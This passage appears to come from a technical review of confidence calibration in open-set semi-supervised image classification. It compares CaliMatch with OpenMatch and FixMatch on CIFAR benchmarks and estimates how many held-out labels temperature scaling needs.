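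For each known class k, the detector estimates the probability qₖ that the image belongs to that class. The method multiplies each qₖ by the classifier's probability pₖ, adds up the products and rejects the image if the sum is 0.5 or less. If the classifier gives 0.96 to "dog" and 0.04 to "cat", while the detector gives them 0.30 and 0.10, the sum is 0.29, so the method rejects the image despite the classifier's high confidence.

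The main experiment on CIFAR-100 used 5,000 labelled images from 50 classes and 20,000 unlabelled images, 60% of which came from the other 50 classes. The baseline was OpenMatch, a version of FixMatch with a similar detector but no calibration.

| What the method calibrates | Accuracy | ECE of the classifier | ECE of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (OpenMatch) | 65.7% | 25.6% | 33.8% |
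| Detector only | 66.2% | 22.3% | 14.9% |
| Classifier only | 67.0% | 3.3% | 32.0% |
| Both | 68.6% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

The classifier's ECE fell by 23 points. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, so roughly 20 points of the drop came from lower confidence. No other method in this section had such a large effect. This result is good evidence that overconfidence persists because pseudo-labelling lacks a correction from true labels. However, calibrating the detector did not improve its detection of unknown classes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.70 for OpenMatch and 0.69 for the full method.

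In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with the same amount of unknown-class data, OpenMatch had an ECE of 11.5%. Label smoothing of the classifier reduced this to 8.2%, and mixup reduced it to 6.0%. Margin-based label smoothing, on which Mishra and colleagues modelled their penalty, reduced it to 9.2%. CaliMatch had an ECE of 2.9%.

CaliMatch's correction requires labelled validation data, which amounted to 10% of the training dataset. If that dataset is the standard CIFAR-100 training set, 10% is 5,000 images, as many as the labelled images used for training. The results therefore don't show how well CaliMatch would work with only a few hundred labels in total.

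In the same experiments, pseudo-labels did not always increase overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, a supervised network trained on only the labelled images had an ECE of 34.0% and an accuracy of 60.2%, while FixMatch had an ECE of 25.7% and an accuracy of 64.7%. The supervised network's estimated mean confidence was also higher, at 94% against 90%. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite with pretrained transformers and far fewer labels per class. On CIFAR-10, the two ECEs were almost equal, but FixMatch's mean confidence was about 8 points higher. Whether pseudo-labels add to overconfidence therefore seems to depend on how overconfident the network would be without them.

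### Temperature scaling with few labels

Temperature scaling after training is much simpler than any of these methods, but it needs labelled images that the network has not trained on. Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute, because if they match the network's own predictions, every prediction counts as correct and overconfidence cannot be detected.

Fang and colleagues tried a more flexible form of temperature scaling, using pseudo-labels instead of true labels. It lowered FlexMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels from 16.9% to 16.5%, compared with 14.7% for their own method. This is weak evidence about ordinary temperature scaling, which uses true labels.

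A rough calculation shows how many labels that would take. Suppose one chooses the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy on n held-out images. Chance affects the measured accuracy a, so on new images the two will differ by an amount with a standard deviation of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a network with 70% accuracy, this gives the following values.

| Held-out labels | Remaining difference between mean confidence and accuracy |
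|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points |

FixMatch with 2,500 CIFAR-100 labels had about this accuracy and an ECE of 21.2%. Fitting a temperature on even 100 held-out labels would remove most of that calibration error. The final ECE would be somewhat higher than the values in the table, because a single temperature leaves some error, but it would probably still be well below CalibrateMix's 12.7%.

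Holding out labels raises the error rate much more when there are only a few hundred. Going by Mishra and colleagues' results for FixMatch on CIFAR-100, someone with 400 labels could train on all of them and get an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 13.5%. Training on 200 and using the other 200 to fit the temperature would bring mean confidence within about 3 points of accuracy, but the error rate would be 31.3%. Holding out 50 labels would be a more sensible compromise for most purposes.

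A few hundred labels can also be enough to fit a temperature but too few to check the result. With 200 test images, 15 bins and confidences near 0.7, a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 10 points from noise alone. The signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy is a better check at this sample size.

*CaliMatch* argues for calibrating during training because temperature scaling cannot undo the effect of wrong pseudo-labels on the network's weights, and the 3-point gain in accuracy supports this. But someone who mainly wants reliable probabilities needs to know whether calibrating during training beats plain temperature scaling with the same total number of labels. The comparisons described here do not test this, because Loh and colleagues excluded temperature scaling for needing held-out data and the others cover only methods that act during training.
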